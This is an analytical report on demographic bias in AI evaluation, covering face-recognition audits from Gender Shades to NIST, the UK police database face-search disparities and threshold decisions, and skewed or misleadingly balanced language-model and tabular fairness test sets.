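To check whether photo quality explained the gap, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at the results for the 437 South African portraits, which were consistent in quality and included both skin types. Microsoft's product still misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women, IBM's 33.1% and Face++'s 36.0%, while none of the three misclassified any lighter-skinned women. There were only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so a product with a true error rate of 7% would have about a one in seven chance of making no mistakes on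 them. But the high error rates for darker-skinned women come from about 154 portraits, so photo quality cannot be the whole explanation. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), which used a close copy of the benchmark, also describes the portraits as uniform enough to make pose and lighting less likely causes.

Skin colour may not be the cause either. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) cites a study in which Muthukumar concluded that skin type had a minimal effect on an open-source classifier's answers. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) distinguishes a difference between groups of real people from the effect of changing skin colour alone. A collection of portraits can measure only the first, since the groups may also differ in hair length and other features.

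This is a sound objection to the claim that the products reacted to skin colour itself, but Buolamwini and Gebru had already suggested that darker skin might go together with face shapes, or ways of presenting oneself as a woman or man, that were rare in the training data. The cause doesn't change how often a product misclassifies African women, but it matters for the repair, because brightening dark photos won't help a product trained on too few photos of African women.

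### The 2019 re-test

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, ran the same benchmark on newer versions of the three products, and on products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. The three companies named in the first audit had all released new versions within seven months of it. Their error rates fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by 5.7 to 8.3 points overall. The highest original rate for darker-skinned women was 34.7%, so all three companies must have ended at 17% or lower.

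| | Overall error | Error for darker-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8.66% | 31.37% |
| Kairos | 6.60% | 22.50% |

Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the benchmark but more than three quarters of Amazon's errors. Amazon's error rate for everybody else works out at about 2.5%.

The speed of the improvement suggests that the named companies could have fixed much of the problem earlier, and that public criticism gave them a reason to. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos supports this, but it isn't a controlled experiment, because nobody had measured those two companies' products on the benchmark in 2017. They may have been improving too, from a worse starting point. The named companies also knew which test they had failed, so they may have improved their products mainly for portraits like those in the benchmark, rather than for darker-skinned women generally. Nobody can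 check this by re-testing on the same portraits, so public audits need new photographs as well as repeated tests.

### Disputes about the photographs and settings

The subjects of parliamentary portraits face the camera in good light, and politicians differ from the rest of the population in age and dress. Buolamwini and Gebru chose these portraits as an easy test and expected more errors on everyday pictures, which is reasonable, but they did not test this. The results on the portraits are good evidence that the products treated groups unequally, but much weaker evidence of how often a particular customer would see an error.

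Amazon publicly disputed its result, objecting that the researchers had not used its latest software or the confidence threshold it recommended for police work. With such a threshold, a customer ignores any answer whose confidence score falls below it. The complaint about outdated software is fair if a company has since fixed the fault, but a threshold can change the harm without removing it. In the 2017 test, IBM's product gave confidence scores close to 1 for lighter-skinned people, but scores as low as about 0.75 for darker-skinned women. A strict threshold would have replaced some of its wrong answers with no answer, mostly for darker-skinned women. Microsoft and Face++ returned only a label, so their customers could not have applied a threshold.

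### Guessing sex and matching faces are different tasks

Amazon also pointed out that guessing someone's sex is different from recognising them. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) likewise treats research on the two tasks as separate. A face recognition system converts each photograph into a list of numbers, compares two lists, and reports a match if their similarity is above a threshold. It doesn't need to classify either person's sex, so it could correctly match two photographs of the same woman even if another program classified her as a man.

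The 2018 error rates therefore don't directly measure false matches, which can lead the police to the wrong person. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to mistaken matches, as of March 2026.

*The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the US technology policy think tank ITIF, went further and argued that the best face recognition was neither racist nor sexist. It relied on NIST's 2019 tests, in which some highly accurate algorithms showed no detectable group differences in false positives when searching a database. That is a good reason not to judge every product by the worst ones. But in the same tests, many algorithms produced more false matches for women, for East Asian and African people, and for the old and very young.

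High accuracy also does not guarantee equal treatment. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a presentation by the NIST scientist who works on these tests, gives the example of a leading algorithm from December 2020 whose false match rates varied widely with country of birth, sex and age.

### NIST's results in 2026

The overall accuracy of face matching is now high. By March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, more than 350 algorithms had entered NIST's test of matching one photograph to another. The algorithm ranked 112th on border photographs missed about 1% of true matches at a threshold that allows one false match per million comparisons.

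Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported in September that differences between demographic groups had persisted in the latest results. Grother's June presentation gives results for an algorithm that the company Innovatrics submitted in 2023. With the same threshold for every group, it falsely matched two Polish men aged 20 to 35 in about one in 16,000 comparisons. The rate was one in 200 for two Kenyan women aged 20 or under and one in 72 for two Nigerian women over 65.

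Searching a database multiplies the chances of a false match, so the database's make-up matters as well. Grother gives an example with 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 within the smaller group, 1 in 10 million within the larger one, and zero between them. If the operator searches for 1,000 people from each group who are not in the database, the expected number of false positives is:

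- smaller group: 1,000 × 20,000 ÷ 100,000 = 200
- larger group: 1,000 × 80,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 8

The algorithm is 100 times worse at telling members of the smaller group apart, but the gap in false positives is only 25-fold because the database contains fewer people from that group.

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes an algorithm whose false positive rate in searches was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. But the database held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If false matches occur mostly within a group and grow in proportion to its size, the rate per person in the database was about 60 times as high for East Asian women and 50 times as high for West African women. In that case,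 the algorithm was almost equally bad at distinguishing members of either group, which is not apparent from the published rates. For some algorithms, false matches do not grow in proportion to group size, and NIST warns against applying its rates to other databases.

Another algorithm in NIST's explanation has smaller gaps, with no group's rate more than three times that of Eastern European women. Vendors have begun to advertise how they rank on this measure. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that NIST's latest results put it in the "top tier" for fairness in false positives. A high rank shows that a product does better than its competitors, but not how large its remaining gaps are.

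Grother advises operators to measure false positives for each group and to avoid algorithms with large differences between groups. Operators can also raise the threshold, though the system will then miss more true matches.

### How NIST's photographs differ

Developers could download the early benchmarks, which consisted largely of photographs of public figures or photographs from the web. NIST keeps its test images secret and takes many of them from government records, including visa applications, border crossings and police mugshots. The database in its search test contains about 350,000 people. Its groups differ in size, but even the smallest has more than 10,000 members, compared with the 22 darker-skinned women in IJB-A.

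NIST has no skin-type labels in this test and uses country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. To make that work, it chose countries with little recent migration from other continents, which excludes the United States, Britain and France. The results may therefore be a poor guide to the gap in accuracy between, say, Black and white people born in London.

Photo quality also affects the two kinds of error differently. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that missed matches depend heavily on the photograph, for example when a camera underexposes dark skin. False matches can differ between groups even in excellent photographs, partly because some groups were scarce in the training data. But Grother warns that very low resolution can also cause false matches. The search test uses carefully taken visa photographs to search medium-quality border images, so it doesn't measure how large the gaps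 would be for a blurred face from a street camera.

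## Face searches in the UK Police National Database

British police search custody photographs with face recognition software that produces false matches much more often for some groups than for others. The evidence comes from a government-commissioned test on a purpose-built set of faces. Unlike the older benchmarks that Gender Shades criticised, the set contained enough Black women to measure how the software performed for them.

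### How a search works

Suppose a shop's camera films a thief whom nobody recognises. An officer can submit a still from the film, called the probe image, to the Police National Database, which holds photographs taken when people were detained at police stations. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test describes what follows:

1. The software compares the probe with the custody photographs and lists the most similar ones. If the police have set a threshold, it leaves out any photograph that scores below it.
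2. A trained operator compares the listed faces, called candidates, with the probe by eye.
3. If the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer reviews it and looks for other evidence.

The Home Office puts the collection at about 19 million images and the number of searches at about 25,000 a month. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, gives a lower figure of more than 16.5 million facial records. Face searches began in 2013, and an upgrade followed in 2021. The company Cognitec supplies the software.

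If the thief has no photograph in the database, every candidate is the wrong person. The false positive identification rate is the share of such searches that return at least one candidate above the threshold, so a search that lists one wrong person counts the same as one that lists fifty.

### The laboratory's test

In winter 2023, the Home Office commissioned the test from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, which published the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The test used photographs of 401 volunteers, who were either actors and extras from agencies or teenage police cadets. London's Metropolitan Police had collected the photographs in 2022 to test another company's software. The photographs included custody-style portraits, selfies, and pictures taken indoors and outdoors with phones and cameras.

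The laboratory searched for the volunteers among about 180,000 real custody photographs, roughly 30,000 each of Asian, Black and white women and men. It ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's own portrait in the database and 3,914 without it.

When the portrait was there and no threshold applied, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. Anyone who stopped at this result would have concluded that it worked almost perfectly for every group. The large differences appeared in the searches for people who were not in the database. This table gives the results at a threshold of 0.80:

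| | People tested | False positive identification rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 168 | 0.04% | 0–0.1% |
| Asian | 98 | 4.0% | 1.8–6.2% |
| Black | 111 | 5.5% | 2.6–8.4% |
| Black women | 60 | 9.9% | 4.8–15.0% |
| Black men | 51 | 0.4% | 0–1.0% |

The intervals here extend about two of the laboratory's published standard errors in either direction. They are wide because precision depends more on the number of people than on the number of photographs. Nearly 600 searches used pictures of Black women, but a woman who closely resembles somebody in the database can cause false matches in several of her pictures.

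The interval for white people is the least reliable. They account for about 1,600 of the searches, and 0.04% of 1,600 is less than one, so their rate probably comes from a single false match. One or two more false matches would have doubled or tripled the rate. The data are strong enough to show that the rate was much lower for white people, but not to give an exact ratio.

### What the average for Black people hides

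The 5.5% rate for Black people describes neither the women nor the men. It is their average, weighted by the number of each in the test:

(60 × 9.9% + 51 × 0.4%) ÷ 111 = 5.5%

In 1,000 searches for Black women who are not in the database, about 99 would return a false match, compared with about four in 1,000 for Black men. Reporting results by ethnicity alone would therefore understate the false match rate for Black women and greatly overstate it for Black men at this threshold.

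The average also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory cites arrest figures in which women make up about 11% of Black people arrested. With that mix, the rate for Black people would fall to 1.4%. The same calculation would raise the rate for Asian people from 4.0% to 5.1%, because Asian men had a higher rate than Asian women. Asian people would then have a higher rate than Black people, reversing the original order, even though the software treated every face as before.

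A test set that copied the arrest figures would have been more realistic in one sense, but only about four of its 401 people would have been Black women. The balanced set was better for finding the disparity, and the arrest figures are better for estimating how many false matches it causes.

### How the threshold changes the conclusion

The laboratory repeated its analysis at five thresholds. The second column shows how often the software found people who were in the database, and the others show false positive identification rates.

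| Threshold | Right person found | Everyone | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.90, there is no disparity in false positives. At 0.80, the disparity seems to affect Black women but hardly any Black men. At 0.70, the false positive rate for Black men is about three times the rate for white men.

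The difference between the rates for Black women and white women grows from about 10 percentage points at 0.80 to 57 at 0.70. The ratio between them falls from about 100 to five, which makes the change look like an improvement. The difference is the better guide to harm because each additional point means more searches that list the wrong people.

A high threshold still leaves some disparities, because it also discards correct matches. Of the people who were in the database, the software found 97.9% of Asian people, 91.3% of white people and 86.9% of Black people at a threshold of 0.90. Black men had the lowest rate of any group, at 83.0%. A missed match does little harm to the person in the photograph, who goes unidentified, but it may matter a great deal to the victim of the crime.

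The laboratory judged the differences in false positives at 0.85 too small to be statistically significant. It counts a system as equitable if the variation between groups is not significant. This standard is weak on its own, because a smaller test is easier to pass. With 60 Black women, a true rate of 1.2% is hard to distinguish from zero.

The Home Office and police chiefs have refused to say which threshold the police use. But the Home Office did say that, at that threshold, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, the software achieved this only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, so the disparity at the police threshold is probably at least as large as at 0.80. That is hard to reconcile with the Home Office's description of the problem as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

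### Who appears on the list

These rates are based on the group of the person in the probe image, but a false match harms somebody else, whose custody photograph appears on the list. The two people usually but not always belong to the same group, so the laboratory also calculated who would be the top candidate in searches for people not in the database. The table uses its results for searches that follow the arrest figures.

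| | Share of people searched for | Share of wrong top candidates, no threshold | Share of wrong top candidates, threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 47% | 29% |

The laboratory points out that the choice of probe images can affect these shares more than the software's bias does. If the police searched for all six groups equally often, white men would make up 4% of wrong top candidates at this threshold, instead of 29%. The chance that a search returned anybody would rise from 13% to 34%.

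Even so, with the arrest mix, Black women were 1% of the people searched for but 9% of the wrong top candidates. This is partly because one sixth of the photographs in the test's database showed Black women, presumably a much larger share than in a real custody database. But the database was the same with and without the threshold, so the rise from 4% to 9% comes from the higher scores of false matches to Black women.

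National arrest figures are only a rough guide to the ethnic mix of real searches. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner reports that the Metropolitan Police ran 31,078 searches of the database in 2023–24, compared with 3,813 by Police Scotland. London has a much larger share of Black and Asian residents than the country as a whole, so the Metropolitan Police's heavy use could make the mix of searches quite different from that of national arrests.

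### When officials learned of the disparity

The government had some warning of bias before it commissioned the laboratory. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the Home Office tested the upgraded software in 2022. The software returned seven times as many correct matches as before the 2021 upgrade, but false positives were higher for women than for men, and performance varied between racial groups. Earlier versions had performed worse and had similar biases.

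The later dates come from a minister's written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026). The laboratory shared its first findings with the Home Office in March 2024, and ministers learned of the bias in October 2024. The Home Office received the final report in April 2025 and an updated version for publication in October 2025. It published the results on 4 December 2025, 21 months after it received the first findings.

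The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police about their use of data. But according to the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), it learned of the bias only in the week before it issued the statement on 5 December.

In 2025, while the laboratory's findings were still unpublished, Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reported that the police inspectorate wanted forces to "fully exploit" these searches and to check images against the database before closing an investigation. The public therefore could not weigh that advice against the findings.

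### The threshold goes up and comes down

Wilding and Boffey obtained documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council showing that police chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings in September 2024. The council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%.

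The harm from losing three quarters of the results depends on how many of the lost results were correct. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold all the way from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only 8% of the correct matches. If police searches behaved the same way, the 14 results left in every 100 searches would include at least 92% of the correct ones. That would mean at most 15 of the original 56 results contained the right person, and at least 41 were false leads.

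However, police images are often much worse than the laboratory's. A blurred face from a street camera may get a low score even against the right custody photograph, and a high threshold would discard it. If this happened, the forces had good reason to complain. The figures of 56% and 14% don't show whether it did, because they count possible matches without separating correct ones from incorrect ones. Before deciding which threshold to keep, the police could have checked a sample of the lost results against the outcomes of the investigations, by ethnicity and sex.

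The police chiefs' lead for the database, quoted by DESIblitz, defended the reversal as a way to "best protect the public from those who could cause harm". The police had also reissued training and guidance so that operators would apply the existing safeguards. The main safeguard is human review, which can remove some false matches. But the laboratory tested only the software, so its results do not show how many mistakes the reviewers catch, or whether they catch them equally well for every group. Reviewing the matches is also difficult because the software selects the faces that most resemble the suspect's.

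According to the documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. That is some reassurance, but it does not cover people whom officers questioned or investigated and then stopped pursuing. The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, described the fault as a "concerning in-built bias". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* reported that the association attributed the lack of evidence of harm in any individual case to luck more than design.

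### Did the software become less fair?

The evidence does not show that the software became less fair after release. To establish that, somebody would have to run comparable tests at two dates, at the same threshold, and find that the gap had changed. The laboratory's figures cover only one version of the software and one set of photographs. The 2022 tests had already found differences by sex and race, so the disparity was probably present when the police began using the upgraded software in 2021. It was discovered late and disclosed even later, but it is not a clear case of emergent bias.

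Two things did change after release. One was the number of searches. Police ran more than half a million between 2018 and 2024, and POST counts 252,798 in 2024 alone. More searches mean more false matches even if every group's false match rate stays the same.

The other was the threshold. Raising it narrowed the gap between groups, and lowering it presumably restored the gap, all within about a month and without any change to the software. An auditor comparing results from before and after the reversal would have seen the system become less fair, and could easily have blamed the software for the effect of a police decision.

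### The replacement

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test with the same volunteers and almost the same database. Idemia's algorithm scores matches on a different scale. In the test, no wrong candidate scored above 3,051 and no correct match scored below 3,981. With any threshold between those scores, the software found everybody who was in the database and returned nobody for those who were not, so error rates did not differ between groups.

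Outside that range, differences reappeared. Thresholds on the two scales are not comparable, so the fairest comparison uses settings with similar overall false positive identification rates:

| | Cognitec, 2.7% overall | Idemia, 2.0% overall | Idemia, 5.0% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% | 9.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 2.1% | 5.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 2.8% | 6.7% |
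| White women | 0.1% | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| White men | 0.0% | 1.9% | 3.8% |

Black women still had the highest rate, but it was about three times the rate for white women instead of about 100 times. At these two Idemia settings, the differences by ethnicity and sex were not statistically significant. At a much stricter setting, where the software found 95% of the people in the database, some differences in missed matches were statistically significant. The software found 90.2% of Black women and 95.3% of Black men. A Home Office spokesperson's statement that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias" is therefore too broad. The department's written summary more accurately says that the algorithm can be used at settings with no significant variation.

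The perfect result also might not hold for a new set of faces, because the laboratory found the error-free range from the scores of the same photographs on which it reported no errors. The test included only 60 Black women. Even if about 5% of Black women were prone to a false match at such a threshold, a test of that size would have about a one in twenty chance of finding none.

The police database is also about 100 times larger than the test's. More photographs mean more chances of a close resemblance, which raises the highest wrong score. Poor images lower the correct scores. Together, these effects could close the gap between 3,051 and 3,981. Custody photographs can be poor too. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports a review that found a "sizeable portion" of those collected between 2019 and 2024 unusable for forensic face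 recognition.

As of December 2025, the Home Office planned to test the Idemia algorithm in police work early in 2026 and expected it to come into use that year. It also said the laboratory's results would inform the new service's settings and operator training. The choice of threshold will matter as much as it did for Cognitec's software, because forces that want more leads will again have a reason to ask for a lower one.

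The government also asked the police inspectorate to find out whether the bias had affected anyone, in an inspection due to start by the end of March 2026. Inspectors would need to trace what happened to people the software wrongly listed, including those the police never arrested, and poor records could make this difficult. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that the ICO's 2026 audits found weaker compliance for these searches than for live face recognition, and that the ICO called for clearer records and checks for bias.

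The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (November 2026) announced new legislation and an independent watchdog. The watchdog could prevent another long delay only if the police had to give it their test results and tell it whenever they changed a threshold.

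## Language-model test sets: skewed questions and flattering balanced samples

*Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (Kraft, Simon and Schimmler, 2025) examined 20 benchmarks that test language models on questions with known answers. Men and Western places dominated many of them, much as lighter-skinned men dominated the older face benchmarks. Some fairness studies have made the opposite mistake, testing models on samples so carefully balanced that gaps present in the real population shrank or disappeared.

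### What the questions are about

Kraft and colleagues began with 30 popular benchmarks. Twenty were the most cited ones still in active use, and the other ten appeared most often in reports on leading language models in September 2024. They read the paper that introduced each benchmark and analysed the content of 20 of them in three steps:

1. They identified the people, places and events in the questions and answers. Some benchmarks already link to Wikipedia articles. For the rest, a program called an entity linker recognised names and matched them to entries.
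2. They looked up each entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and retrieved the person's sex, occupation and religion, and any associated places.
3. They counted how often each value appeared.

The benchmarks based on Wikipedia contained many more men than women. One of them, DROP, uses only history articles and summaries of American football games. WinoGrande and HellaSwag, which test common sense, were the most even. In CommonsenseQA the linker found 28 male and 5 female names, too few to say much, so the researchers also searched for gendered words and found "he", "man" or "his" in 179 questions and "she", "woman", "her" or "hers" in 49.

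Places were just as uneven. The table shows the most frequent countries among the place names linked to two benchmarks:

| | BoolQ | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 56% | 31% |
| United Kingdom | 9% | 15% |
| Next most frequent | Canada, 2% | Brazil and Japan, 4% each |

In GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the most common occupations included several kinds of athlete for men and leaned towards entertainment for women. This result is less convincing than the others because maths problems are mostly about invented people, and the linker may have matched an ordinary first name to a famous athlete.

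Whether a share is too large depends on the comparison. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, but BoolQ's questions come from Google searches, and people who search in English may well ask about the United States more than about any other country. Kraft and colleagues accept that the right mix depends on a benchmark's purpose, but they found no benchmark paper that justified its mix, so they used equal shares as their standard. No group of users asks equally often about every country, so this standard is too strict for predicting how users will fare. It is more reasonable for a benchmark that developers advertise as a test of general knowledge.

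### Who wrote them

People wrote the questions in 20 of the 30 benchmarks, and half of the benchmarks used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Of the 29 papers that describe human annotators, 17 give no information about the annotators' backgrounds, and none gives their age, sex or ethnicity. The few that name a country or region name only the United States, Canada or North America. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle co-wrote 13 of the papers, and researchers at the University of Washington co-wrote eight. All but one of the benchmarks are entirely in English.

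This fits the geographical skew, but Kraft and colleagues had too little information about the annotators to test whether the annotators' backgrounds caused it. The paper on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, does describe a cause directly. It reports that the question writers tended to use masculine pronouns for scientists.

### How a skewed set picks the winner

The table compares two invented models, one of which knows more about the United States. It uses the American share of place names in each benchmark as the share of its questions about the United States.

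| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on American questions | 92% | 80% |
| Correct on other questions | 66% | 78% |
| Overall score with 56% American questions, as in BoolQ | 80.6% | 79.1% |
| Overall score with 31% American questions, as in StrategyQA | 74.1% | 78.6% |

Model X scores higher whenever more than half the questions are American. A developer choosing between the two models by their score on a BoolQ-style test would then release the one that serves most of the world worse. Similarly, a test set with more questions about famous men than famous women favours a model that answers questions about the men more accurately.

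The skew affects the score only if the model's accuracy differs between the two kinds of question. One CommonsenseQA question asks what a man working hard on his sculpture was practising, and a model needs no special knowledge of men to answer it. But the skew also makes any such difference harder to detect. At 80% accuracy, a score based on 49 questions has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

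Kraft and colleagues did not test any models, so their study doesn't show how much the skew changes real rankings. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) provide the closest evidence in *The Flaw of Averages*. They ran 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, sorted each benchmark's questions into clusters on which a model behaved similarly, and then removed questions that were too much alike. On benchmarks where performance was uneven, such as the medical set PubMedQA, this often changed overall accuracy significantly. Accuracy on BoolQ stayed comparatively stable.

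BoolQ's American skew may still be harmful, because the clusters come from the models' behaviour and need not correspond to countries. *The Benchmark Trap* predicts that the effect will extend to questions about different demographic groups, which is plausible but needs a direct test.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend publishing a measure called Harmony next to accuracy. It runs from 0 to 1 and is meant to be high when the average represents every cluster well. Each cluster receives a weight that grows with its size and shrinks as its score moves away from the average, and Harmony measures how evenly these weights are spread. The measure can fail badly when there are two clusters. If half the questions are about men and half about women, and a model correctly answers 90% of the first half and 50% of the second, both scores are 20 points from the average, so the weights are equal and Harmony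 is 1. Publishing the two scores would be simpler and more informative.

### When a balanced sample makes a model look fair

Some researchers now use language models to make predictions from tables of data, such as whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Several studies reported that well-chosen examples in the prompt made these predictions fairer. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (April 2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues noticed that those studies typically used test sets with equal numbers of people from each group and with each outcome.

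To measure the effect, they used GPT-4o-mini to predict incomes in Adult, a widely used set of US census records. They tried nine prompting methods, one without examples and eight with different selections of examples. They tested each method on 512 people balanced by group and income, and on 512 people drawn at random, which preserves the real proportions. They repeated this three times, once with sex and once with race as the group, and used three measures of unfairness:

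- the flagging gap, here the difference in the share of each group that the model predicts to be high earners;
- the gap in true positive rate;
- the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

All three measures ignore the direction of a gap. Fairness was significantly better on the balanced samples in four of the six comparisons (66.7%), which applied the three measures to two groupings. Of the 54 results for individual methods, 42 were better on the balanced samples.

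Balancing a test set can shrink a gap, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model is somewhat better at recognising high earners among men than among women, and also overestimates men's incomes more often.

| | Men | Women | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| High earners correctly flagged | 75% | 65% | 10 |
| Low earners wrongly flagged | 12% | 8% | 4 |
| Share flagged if half of each group are high earners | 43.5% | 36.5% | 7 |
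| Share flagged if 30% of men and 10% of women are high earners | 30.9% | 13.7% | 17.2 |

The proportions in the last row are close to those in the census records. As in the earlier example of a disease that became more common in one group, base rates affect the flagging gap but not the true and false positive rates. Balancing the outcomes therefore removes most of the flagging gap. On a balanced sample, the flagging gap cannot exceed the average of the gaps in those two rates, so it adds almost no information beyond the error rates.

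The study's own results allow a check of this, because Li and colleagues also ran the eight methods that use examples on a fifth of the dataset, about 9,000 people in real proportions. The table shows the average gaps across those eight methods, in percentage points:

| | Balanced, 512 people | Real proportions, 512 people | Real proportions, about 9,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging gap by sex | 6.5 | 15.0 | 15.4 |
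| Gap in true positive rate by sex | 8.6 | 8.0 | 10.3 |
| Flagging gap by race | 4.2 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Gap in true positive rate by race | 7.6 | 16.2 | 7.0 |

As expected, the flagging gap more than doubles with real proportions and is about the same in the large test as in the small one. The gap in true positive rate by race also doubles in the small random samples, but it falls back to 7 points in the large test, so the increase was probably mostly chance. A random sample of 512 people from these records contains only about a dozen high earners who are not white, so an estimate of their true positive rate can easily be 25 points too high or too low. Because the measure ignores the direction of the gap, such errors inflate the average. The balanced sample has 128 such people, which reduces the margin of error to about 8 points.

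Li and colleagues conclude that balanced tests inflate fairness and that researchers should mainly use realistic proportions. They are right about the flagging gap. They compared the two kinds of sample only with GPT-4o-mini, but the arithmetic applies to any model. For error rates, however, their balanced samples came closer to the large test on race than their random ones did. The model's average accuracy was also lower on the balanced samples, at about 73%, than on the random ones, at 79%.

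### When the labels themselves are unfair

Both kinds of sample rely on the recorded outcomes being right. That is reasonable for income, but a record of whom employers invited to interview includes any discrimination by those employers. In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues studied this problem with data from an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent 40,208 invented résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. The researchers designed the résumés to be equally good and to differ meaningfully only in the applicant's age, so the callback rates should have been equal without discrimination. Employers called back 19% of applicants aged about 30 and 14% of those aged about 50 or 65.

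Sariola and colleagues trained models to predict callbacks and had each model select the top 16% of applicants. They tried a common remedy, equalizing base rates, by randomly deleting rejected older applicants from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate. They then compared false positive rates, here the share of rejected applicants whom the model selected.

With the original test labels, a random forest's false positive rate was 3.1 points higher for older applicants, which suggested that the remedy had overcorrected and the model now slightly favoured them. After the researchers corrected the test labels for age discrimination, the rate was 4.2 points higher for younger applicants. For a neural network, the gap with the corrected labels was 9.5 points in favour of younger applicants.

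Their own invented example shows how corrected labels can reveal a larger gap:

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded rejections | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, selected by the model | 30 | 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 20% |
| Rejections after correcting 20 labels in each group | 120 | 80 |
| Of these, selected by the model | 45 | 5 |
| Corrected false positive rate | 37.5% | 6.3% |

The correction turns 20 young people's callbacks into rejections, because they would not have been called at an older age. The model had selected 15 of them, and these now count as false positives. The correction also turns 20 older people's rejections into callbacks. The model had selected 15 of them too, and these selections now count as correct instead of as mistakes. The gap grows from 10 points to about 31, although the model's selections are the same.

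Equalizing base rates cannot solve this, because the remaining labels still reflect the employers' preferences. If an older applicant whom an employer rejected for her age stays in the data, she is still labeled as someone to reject. When the researchers also corrected the training labels, the random forest's gap fell from 4.2 to 1.7 points, though the model ranked applicants slightly less well.

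Because the experiment randomised age, it is well established that this data contains label bias. The exact size of the corrected gaps is less certain. Nobody knows which individuals suffered discrimination, so the researchers estimated each person's chance of a callback at either age and changed labels until the callback rates were equal. They write that they changed labels where age had been decisive, but their published algorithm instead picks the rejected older applicants for whom the estimated effect of age was smallest. Choosing different people could give a different gap.

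Ordinary hiring records would be harder to correct, because the age groups may differ in qualifications. Sariola and colleagues imitated this by resampling the data so that 90% of younger applicants but 10% of older ones spoke Spanish, a skill that employers favoured. The neural network with equalized base rates then favoured older applicants by 11 points when measured against the original test labels, but younger applicants by 27 points when measured against the corrected ones. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, likewise found that how well methods for reducing bias perform depends on the type of bias in the data.

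### When some people never reach the records

A test set can also mislead because certain cases are missing. *Learning Under Localized Minority Imbalance* (Hosseininasab and Shugan, October 2026) studies data in which the rarer outcome goes unrecorded more often for some kinds of case than for others. Its example is bankruptcy, where small firms that fail may disappear from the records while those that survive remain.

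Suppose there are 1,000 small firms, of which 200 fail, and 1,000 large firms, of which 50 fail. The records include every survivor and every large failure, but only 20 of the small failures. The table compares two models for predicting bankruptcy:

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Large failures caught | 90% | 60% |
| Small failures caught | 10% | 60% |
| Caught among the 70 recorded failures | 67% | 60% |
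| Caught among all 250 failures | 26% | 60% |

Model P looks better on any test set drawn from the records because it is good at finding recorded failures. A developer who trained on the same records would probably produce a similar model, since only 2.4% of small firms in the records fail, compared with 5% of large ones.

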